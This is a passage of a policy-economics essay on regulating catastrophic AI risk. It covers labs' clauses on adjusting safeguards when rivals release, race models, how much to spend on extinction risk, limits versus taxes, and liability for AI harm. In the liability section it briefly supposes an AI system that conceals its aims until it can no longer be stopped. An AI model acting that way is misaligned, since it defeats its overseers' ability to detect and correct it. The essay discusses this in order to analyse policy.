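OpenAI announced its version in an April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework. Under the update, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach,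 according to Constantin (2026), but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying it to a new model on 1 September.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. If the risk from the whole industry is high, the company can justify going ahead partly by "keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It must then publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's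 board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

Google and Anthropic use some fixed reference points. Google's misuse thresholds measure extra harm against "a baseline without generative AI", and Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons uses the best models of 2023 as its baseline. A model therefore doesn't stop counting as dangerous under these thresholds just because rivals have matched it. Each company considers rivals later, when it decides whether the danger is acceptable.

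### The case for these clauses

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections" would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet. Google similarly argues that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

Safeguards are also expensive. Constantin puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, which a careless rival could avoid. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for coordinating everyone's pace.

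The clauses may also make companies more candid, because a company that would respond to its rivals anyway might as well say so in advance and explain its reasoning when it responds. Anthropic's policy requires it to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the policy aims for candour but reads it as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

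### What happens when every company uses them

The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition is doubtful. A rival's risk may be unavoidable for Anthropic, but the rival could avoid it, and so could a government with power over both. When every company treats the others' risk as given, nobody is responsible for the total. In the example with the one-month lag, the first company to release would owe $1 trillion and the companies that followed with similar systems would owe nothing, although together they add $50 trillion of expected harm. The harm is overdetermined, as it was with the two factories. Shapley shares would divide the full amount, but with the drawbacks already described.

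The clauses can also make the baseline worse. Suppose five companies each block 99 percent of attempts to misuse their models, and a sixth releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50 percent. Attackers will use the sixth model, so if one of the five loosens its safeguards to 60 percent, it adds little risk and is still more protective than the sixth. At first, the sixth company could fix the problem alone by blocking 99 percent. Once the other five have loosened their safeguards, all six must tighten them, because attackers can switch to any model that remains easy to misuse. OpenAI's promise to check the effect on overall risk doesn't prevent this, since each company is right that its own change adds little risk when it makes it, and each change would pass the check on its own.

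Anthropic's policy contains a partial remedy. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models if necessary. If all developers adopted that rule, high standards would be self-sustaining. But a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from the commitment. Anthropic also promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, but only while it believes its lead is significant.

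### A race that everyone expects to lose

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models what happens when each developer assumes that its rival will go ahead. Two players, such as the United States and China, are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Whoever deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize worth V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

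leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Tan lets π rise with the time τ spent on safety research, as 1 − e^(−λτ), so waiting makes the system safer, though by less and less. A player deploys once leading is better than following. The expected loss (1 − π)D is the same in both lines and cancels, which leaves

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Deploying is worthwhile for the leader in its own right only if its payoff is above zero, which requires

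V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

The table uses invented numbers, with I at 10, π at 80 percent and S at zero, so that the winner takes everything.

| Prize needed before | D = 1,000 | D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| a player deploys to beat its rival | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| the leader expects to gain | 262.5 | 512.5 |
| the two players together expect to gain | 512.5 | 1,012.5 |

With D at 1,000 and a prize of 100, the leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather lead and lose 130 than follow and lose 200. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 262.5 the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region without making either player more cautious. For the same reason, Tan expects that a smaller AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

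The result depends on what happens if a player waits. In Tan's model the rival deploys at once, with an equally unsafe system. If the rival instead needed more time and deployed when π had reached 85 percent, the follower would expect to lose 150 instead of 200. The prize needed to set off the race would then rise from 12.5 to 75, or to 137.5 if D also doubled. A modest lag therefore restores some of the deterrent. A 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, finds that when players can still choose restraint before the race begins, cooperation can be stable if the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model suggests that at least one leading company doesn't think a short wait gives its rivals the whole prize.

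Overconfidence has the opposite effect. Suppose a player believes that its own system is 85 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 80 percent. By the player's estimate, deploying first reduces expected loss by 50 units when D is 1,000, so its marginal risk is negative. The reduction exceeds the cost of 10, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Both players can believe this at once, and deploying first seems more urgent to them if they expect a worse catastrophe.

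### What a tax or penalty would have to cover

In Tan's model, a tax equal to the harm a release adds would be zero if the tax authority assumed that the rival was about to release an equally unsafe system. The authority would instead have to compare the release with a world in which neither player deploys.

Even then, an ordinary Pigouvian tax is too low, because it charges the leader only for the expected harm to the other player, which is 200 in the example with D at 1,000. That is the right amount for a developer with no rival, which already counts its own expected loss of 200. With the tax, it would wait until the prize reached 512.5, the level at which the two players together expect to gain. In a race, the leader also ignores its own expected loss, because it expects to suffer the same loss if its rival goes first. A tax of 200 therefore raises the prize at which it deploys to only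 262.5. Raising it to 512.5 requires a tax of 400, the expected harm to both players.

Tan gets the same result with a penalty that the leader owes only if its system turns out to be unsafe. The penalty has to be 2D, or 2,000 in the example. Nobody could collect it after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so he proposes that developers deposit the money before deploying and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. But he calculates 2D for a penalty owed only when the system is unsafe. If developers lost the deposit for every uncertified deployment, 400 would be enough.

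Tan accepts that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. He treats the result as a guide to the direction of policy, because any penalty makes the players wait for a larger prize. Sharing the prize would also help, and in the example, guaranteeing the follower about 49 percent of it would have the same effect as the full penalty.

Any of these measures has to bind both players, but Tan's players are sovereign states with no common tax authority. If only one faced the tax, the other would still deploy as soon as the prize passed 12.5. The tax would affect who deployed first but not the probability of catastrophe.

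## Deciding about large changes without a marginal price

When a change is too large for a marginal price, decision makers can compare whole futures, set a limit, or make whoever causes the harm pay for it. These approaches call for different knowledge:

| Approach | What the decision maker has to know |
|---|---|
| Choose the level of spending with the highest expected welfare | Welfare with and without the catastrophe, and how far each level of spending lowers the risk |
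| Accept or reject one specified change | Welfare in both futures, and whether the risk is above or below a cutoff |
| Set a limit and derive a price from it | Roughly where the harm becomes unacceptable, and what it costs to stay below that point |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Who caused the harm, and whether anyone will be left to collect |

### Choosing how much to spend

Dietz and Hepburn's remedy for large projects was to compare total welfare on each path. Jones does this for the risk that AI causes human extinction. One representative person has an income y and spends x of it on reducing the risk. With probability p(x), everyone dies at the end of the period. Otherwise life continues, with total future wellbeing V, and β is the weight that V gets today. The person chooses x to maximise

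u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × βV

and the best choice satisfies

u′(y − x) = −p′(x) × βV

The left-hand side is the wellbeing a person loses by giving up one more dollar. The right-hand side is the reduction in extinction risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of everything extinction would destroy. As with the hazard price of carbon, the change in probability is small, but the analyst still has to value the whole loss.

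Jones's baseline is a 1 percent risk over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He sets η at 2 and values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. Ten years from now people will have fewer years left, and after discounting the figure is about 122. If income is 1 and x is the share of it that people spend each year, the condition becomes

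e^(6.93x) = 4.23 × (1 − x)²

and the solution is 15.8 percent of GDP.

Jones also gives a shortcut, which treats the value of an extra dollar as constant and replaces the exponential with a straight line. The best share is then roughly the value of the removable risk, 60 percent of a year's GDP, minus 20 percent to allow for how well the spending works. The result is 40 percent of GDP, two and a half times the full solution. Either simplification alone causes a much smaller error. Keeping the value of a dollar constant gives about 21 percent, and straightening only the exponential gives about 22 percent. Jones says that 40 percent is too large for the approximations to be valid. At half the risk, the shortcut gives about 10 percent and the full solution 8.3 percent, so the marginal method works fairly well once the best response is small.

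### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The full solution is also flawed because Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when he calculates the cost.

Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about 0.41 years of consumption to the person paying, so they pay almost four times what the extra safety is worth to them. When all ten years of cost are included, the first dollar buys safety worth about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend at the baseline is zero.

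With the error corrected, Jones's shares apply to risks ten times as large, so the right answer is 15.8 percent of GDP for a 10 percent risk and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk. These two risks are the median estimates in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. The comparison between the shortcut and the full solution still holds because both contain the same error.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values for the size of the risk, the effect of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and in 33.1 percent of the runs it was zero. Later accounts match the draft. The abstract of Jones's published chapter still supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most scenarios, and Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports both simulation results in rounded form. A rough recalculation suggests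 that if the cost covered every year of spending, zero would be best in more than four fifths of the runs.

That result doesn't show that zero is the right amount in practice, because it depends on an assumed curve for how well spending works, which nobody has measured. In the baseline, the first $31 billion, about 0.1 percent of a year's American GDP, removes only about 3.5 microdooms. The first few billion dollars of safety research may well do far more, because researchers can start with the cheapest and most promising work. On Jones's exponential curve, the first billion is only slightly more productive than the hundredth, so it can't show whether today's small budgets should grow.

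### Whose lives count, and for how much

Jones's baseline includes only people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size, with each future life valued at twice the remaining life of an average adult, raises the best share from 15.8 to 29.5 percent (again, for a risk ten times larger than the one he states).

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think governments should leave out most of that extra value. A government that gave full weight to every possible future person would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept this. They argue that saving present lives is enough to justify spending much more than governments do now. They calculate a 17 percent chance of a global catastrophe in the next century by combining the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI (10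 percent), engineered pandemics (3 percent) and nuclear war (5 percent). If that risk is constant, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Their case rests on particular measures, such as prototype vaccines and better laboratory safety, which can be good value even where a general programme on Jones's scale is not.

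Even the value of present lives is open to dispute. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that Jones has to treat extinction as the sum of eight billion separate deaths. To see what governments pay to reduce extinction risk, she looks at asteroid defence. The United States spent at most about $3 billion on it over roughly ten years, including a 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's path. She guesses that this spending halved the asteroid risk. On that basis, the country paid about $0.75 million for each American life it expected to save, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach implies.

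The real figure is probably somewhat higher than hers, since she treats any asteroid that could destroy a city as killing the whole population if it lands anywhere in the United States. Without those smaller asteroids, the figure is about $1.2 million, which is still low. One explanation is that people consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier's other explanations seem more plausible. People find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone else for free. Both problems are worse for AI, where the probability is in dispute and a country that holds back gives up income that others can earn. Low spending is therefore weak evidence of what preventing extinction is worth.

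### A yes-or-no decision

Some decisions don't come in amounts. A government deciding whether to allow one very powerful system can't allow 15.8 percent of it. If W₀ is total welfare without the system, W₁ is total welfare if the system works safely, and extinction counts as zero, the government should accept a risk p only if

(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − W₀/W₁. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) calculates this cutoff for an AI that raises growth in consumption per person from 2 to 10 percent a year.

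To value extinction, Jones adds a constant to the standard utility formula and sets it so that a year of life in the United States is worth six times a year's consumption. With η at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become.

He discounts future wellbeing at 2 percent a year, half for impatience (net of births) and half for the chance of dying. The two totals are

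W₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

W₁ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. If AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, W₁ would rise only to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1 percent. People are already at 6 out of a possible 7, and ordinary growth would close most of that gap.

| η | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite | Growth of 10% and death rate halved | Infinite consumption and death rate halved |
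|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Governments usually use values of η in the range where the cutoff changes fastest. At EPA's central value of 1.24, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about an 18 percent risk of extinction for AI that raises growth to 10 percent. A 10 percent risk is acceptable at that value but far too high at η = 2. For an ordinary regulation, the same change in η would alter the price of a tonne of carbon but would seldom decide whether humanity should risk extinction.

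The evidence on η doesn't settle the matter. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, notes that the amount people pay for safety rises less than proportionally, or at most proportionally, with income. In Jones's framework, that implies an η of about 0.3 to 0.8. Utility then has no upper limit, so any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing. It also extrapolates to infinite wealth from studies of people whose incomes differ by modest amounts.

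Longer lives matter more than money once η reaches 2, because extra years keep adding to welfare even when extra consumption runs into the ceiling on utility. If AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, W₁ rises to 458 and the cutoff for acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Much of the argument over how much risk to accept should therefore be about medicine, particularly whether the cures require the dangerous system.

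A lower discount rate can raise or lower the cutoff. When Jones lowers the rate, with η at 2 and no medical benefit, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If the AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 91 percent. The 91 percent figure comes from dividing by a discount rate of only 0.05 percent, and it assumes that the gain in survival lasts forever. Jones gives a more robust example in which a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. Someone who doesn't discount the future would then accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

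### The option to wait

The yes-or-no rule compares using the system now with never using it. If the system could become safer, a government should also compare using it now with using it later.

Suppose the system that raises growth to 10 percent, with η at 2, has a risk of 4 percent today. Using it now gives 0.96 × 341.7, or 328, which is better than the 325 from never using it. But if five years of safety research would halve the risk to 2 percent, living those years as usual and then using the system gives a total of about 332. Using the system today would therefore be a mistake, even though it passes Jones's test. Jones acknowledges this and says his cutoffs apply once delay can no longer lower the risk.

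Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds a pause to Jones's other model, in which society runs an AI for some years and then switches it off. In the version with a six-month pause, the AI brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year it runs, and the pause lowers that yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause usually reduces welfare slightly because people get the growth later. It raises welfare only if utility flattens slowly as income rises and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the yearly risk to 0.9 percent. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.3 percent. Houlden warns against taking the numbers literally. The result depends almost entirely on how much a six-month pause reduces the risk, and the same unknown limits Jones's spending model.

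Houlden also corrects an assumption that favors running the AI. In Jones's model of running an AI for a while, the economy stops growing once the AI is off. If the economy can grow 2 percent without AI, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another the AI should never run.

One practical advantage of a cutoff over a price is that the government doesn't need an exact probability. If the cutoff is 5 percent and every serious estimate lies between 10 and 40 percent, the government can reject the system without knowing which estimate is right. When estimates fall on both sides of the cutoff, Lashkari suggests the cautious rule of judging each option by the worst probability in the plausible range. With estimates from 1 to 10 percent and a cutoff of 5, this rule rejects the system, while a simple average of the two ends, 5.5 percent, makes the decision nearly a toss-up.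 The cautious rule depends heavily on which estimates are included, though, since anyone who can add one frightening estimate can block the system.

The cutoff also has to apply to a whole programme. In the earlier example of fifty releases, the risk from each one is far below a cutoff of 4.9 percent, but the total risk is well above it.

### Prices against quantities

A government can also decide how much of an activity is tolerable and enforce that limit, directly or through a price. In 1974, Martin Weitzman worked out when a limit does better than a tax. In his model, the regulator has to choose between them before knowing what it will cost firms to cut pollution. A tax keeps firms from having to pay more than the tax rate for each unit they cut, but pollution may end up too high or too low. With a limit, the amount of pollution is certain, but firms may have to pay far more than the cuts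 are worth.

Let K be how steeply the cost of another cut rises, D how steeply the harm from another unit of pollution rises, and σ² the variance of the unknown part of the cost. With straight lines for both, the expected advantage of the tax over the limit is

σ² × (K − D) / (2K²)

A tax is better if K is larger than D, and a limit is better if D is larger. In this example, which uses invented numbers, cutting costs $30 a unit more than the regulator expected. The losses below are measured against what the regulator would have chosen with full knowledge.

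| K | D | Loss under the tax | Loss under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $1 | $12.50 | $112.50 |
| $3 | $9 | $337.50 | $37.50 |

In the top row, an extra unit of pollution does nearly the same harm at any level, so it is better to let firms pollute more when cutting pollution is expensive. In the bottom row, harm rises so steeply that even a small overshoot does a lot of damage. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the comparison unless it is correlated with uncertainty about the cost of cutting pollution, because neither a fixed tax nor a fixed limit adjusts to it.

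Carbon dioxide resembles the top row over a year or two, since one year's emissions barely change the total in the air. Over many decades it may resemble the bottom row, because accumulated emissions could cross a threshold. This is a reason to set a firm long-run limit and use a price to guide decisions along the way.

### Carbon prices derived from a target

Britain prices carbon in this way. The government began using the social cost of carbon in 2002, and in 2008 it switched to a price based on the cost of meeting its emissions target. Simon Dietz recommended the same to the United States in a comment published with Ackerman and Stanton, in *Climate Risks and Carbon Prices*. His main reason was that published estimates of the harm from a tonne covered a range about ten times as wide as estimates of the cost of avoiding one, which makes a price based on costs easier to defend. He conceded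 that somebody still has to consider the harm when choosing the target, or the reasoning is circular.

The exact harm from a tonne of emissions stops mattering once it exceeds the cost of the fastest feasible cuts. Ackerman and Stanton recalculated the American government's estimate of that harm for 2010, which was $21 a tonne, using 16 combinations of assumptions about warming, damage and discounting. Their answers ranged from $28 to $893. For 2050 their highest estimate was about $1,500, while the fastest technically feasible cuts were expected to cost $150 to $500 a tonne. Whether the harm is $600 or $1,500, the world should cut emissions as fast as it can, and analysts only have to find the cheapest way to do so.

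This argument works if the harm is above that line, and several of the 16 estimates were below it. Ackerman and Stanton go further and say that a credible risk of such high damage is enough to justify every feasible cut. That doesn't follow from their numbers, because a small chance of $1,500 and a large chance of $50 can average well below $500.

Later proposals refine the British method. Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor argue for starting from a limit on warming because they think the standard models handle immense risks badly. In 2020 Noah Kaufman and colleagues suggested calculating only the prices needed over the next decade or so to put a country on course for net-zero emissions. They would update these prices regularly, since nobody can predict what it will cost to eliminate the last tonnes thirty years from now.

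Joseph Aldy and colleagues defended the social cost of carbon in 2021, arguing that a price derived from a target measures the cost of meeting the target, so it can't show whether the target is worth meeting. If a government tightens its target for political reasons, the price rises even though a tonne of emissions does no more harm than before. A regulator who reports that price as the benefit of a rule is only reporting how ambitious the government is. They are right, so the two kinds of price have different uses. The social cost of carbon helps in choosing a target and in judging a rule where no target exists. Once a government has a binding target, the cost of meeting it is the better guide to which cuts to make first.

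### A limit for AI

Weitzman's comparison also applies to AI. If each improvement in AI adds about the same small amount of risk, a tax or fee would waste less than a fixed limit. If there is a level beyond which developers can no longer control their systems, harm rises sharply there, and a limit set below that level is much safer than any tax. A tax is dangerous near that level because companies expect such large profits from AI that regulators can't predict how far a given tax would slow them.

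A regulator who sets a limit still has to weigh the benefits of going a little further against the chance of triggering a catastrophe, because nobody knows where the threshold is. But they make that judgement once for everybody, instead of turning it into a dollar figure that every company can dispute.

Choosing what to limit is harder, because the available measures, from computing power to perplexity, all have the weaknesses described earlier. The choice of measure also determines whether a price can help divide the permitted amount among companies. Computing power can be added up across companies, so a government could issue permits for a fixed total and let companies trade them, as governments do with emissions. The permit price would reflect what the last unit of computing is worth to AI developers, not how dangerous it is. With only a few large buyers, the richest company might also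 buy most of the permits. Companies couldn't trade permits for capability, because a limit on capability has to apply to each system separately.

Regulators could instead tie the limit to evidence that developers can control their systems, much as Pachocki's proposal would. The main difficulty would then be judging proof of safety instead of measuring danger. This approach suits a cliff in damages better than a fixed number does, because the safe level rises as safeguards improve.

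### Liability for harm that nobody can collect

Liability requires the least from the government beforehand. The developer pays for whatever harm its system does, so it has a reason to estimate the danger itself and to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. Courts need to measure only the harm that has happened.

This works only up to the value of the company. The earlier system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1,000 trillion catastrophe, so its expected harm is $1 billion. If the company that builds it is worth $1 trillion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected payment is $1 million. It therefore has a reason to take only a thousandth of the care it should. If the catastrophe is extinction, the expected payment is zero, because there would be no court, claimant or company left.

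The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed collecting the missing money from smaller accidents that people survive. Courts would add punitive damages when an accident shows that a developer was running a risk of something far worse. Suppose the same system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a near miss that does $100 million of damage. To make the developer face the full $1 billion of expected harm from the catastrophe, a court would have to add $1 trillion to the bill for each near miss, because

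0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The penalty in this example is 10,000 times the actual damage, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The penalty would also bankrupt the company, which brings back the original problem. If near misses were more frequent, happening one time in ten, the extra penalty would fall to $10 billion, which a large developer could pay.

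A court would also have to know how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe, which requires estimating the same tiny probability that liability was supposed to avoid estimating. Some dangers may give no near misses. For example, an AI system that hides its aims until it can't be stopped would cause no smaller accidents for a court to punish. Heavy penalties for near misses also give companies a strong reason to conceal them, so the law would need independent inspectors or protection for whistleblowers.

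Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay a premium before releasing a system, whether or not the system later causes harm. An insurer that expects to pay claims will inspect the system and charge careless developers more. Nuclear power is a partial precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but the law caps their total liability.

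Insurance doesn't solve the problem of extinction by itself. An insurer would sell cover against the end of the world for almost nothing, because it would never have to pay. For catastrophes that people survive, insurance can still leave a gap between the premium and the expected harm. If the developer in the example had to carry $100 billion of cover, a fair premium for the one-in-a-million catastrophe would be $100,000, while the expected harm would be $1 billion.

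Premiums become significant only if the policy also covers punitive damages for near misses. With the one-in-a-thousand near miss and a penalty up to the full $100 billion of cover, the fair premium is about $100 million, a tenth of the expected harm. The premium would vary with how safe the insurer thought the developer was. But many American states forbid or restrict insurance against punitive damages, on the theory that wrongdoers should pay their own penalties. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to set a premium, and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. They may refuse to offer cover, in which case compulsory insurance becomes a ban on release, and the government must again decide whether it wants a ban.
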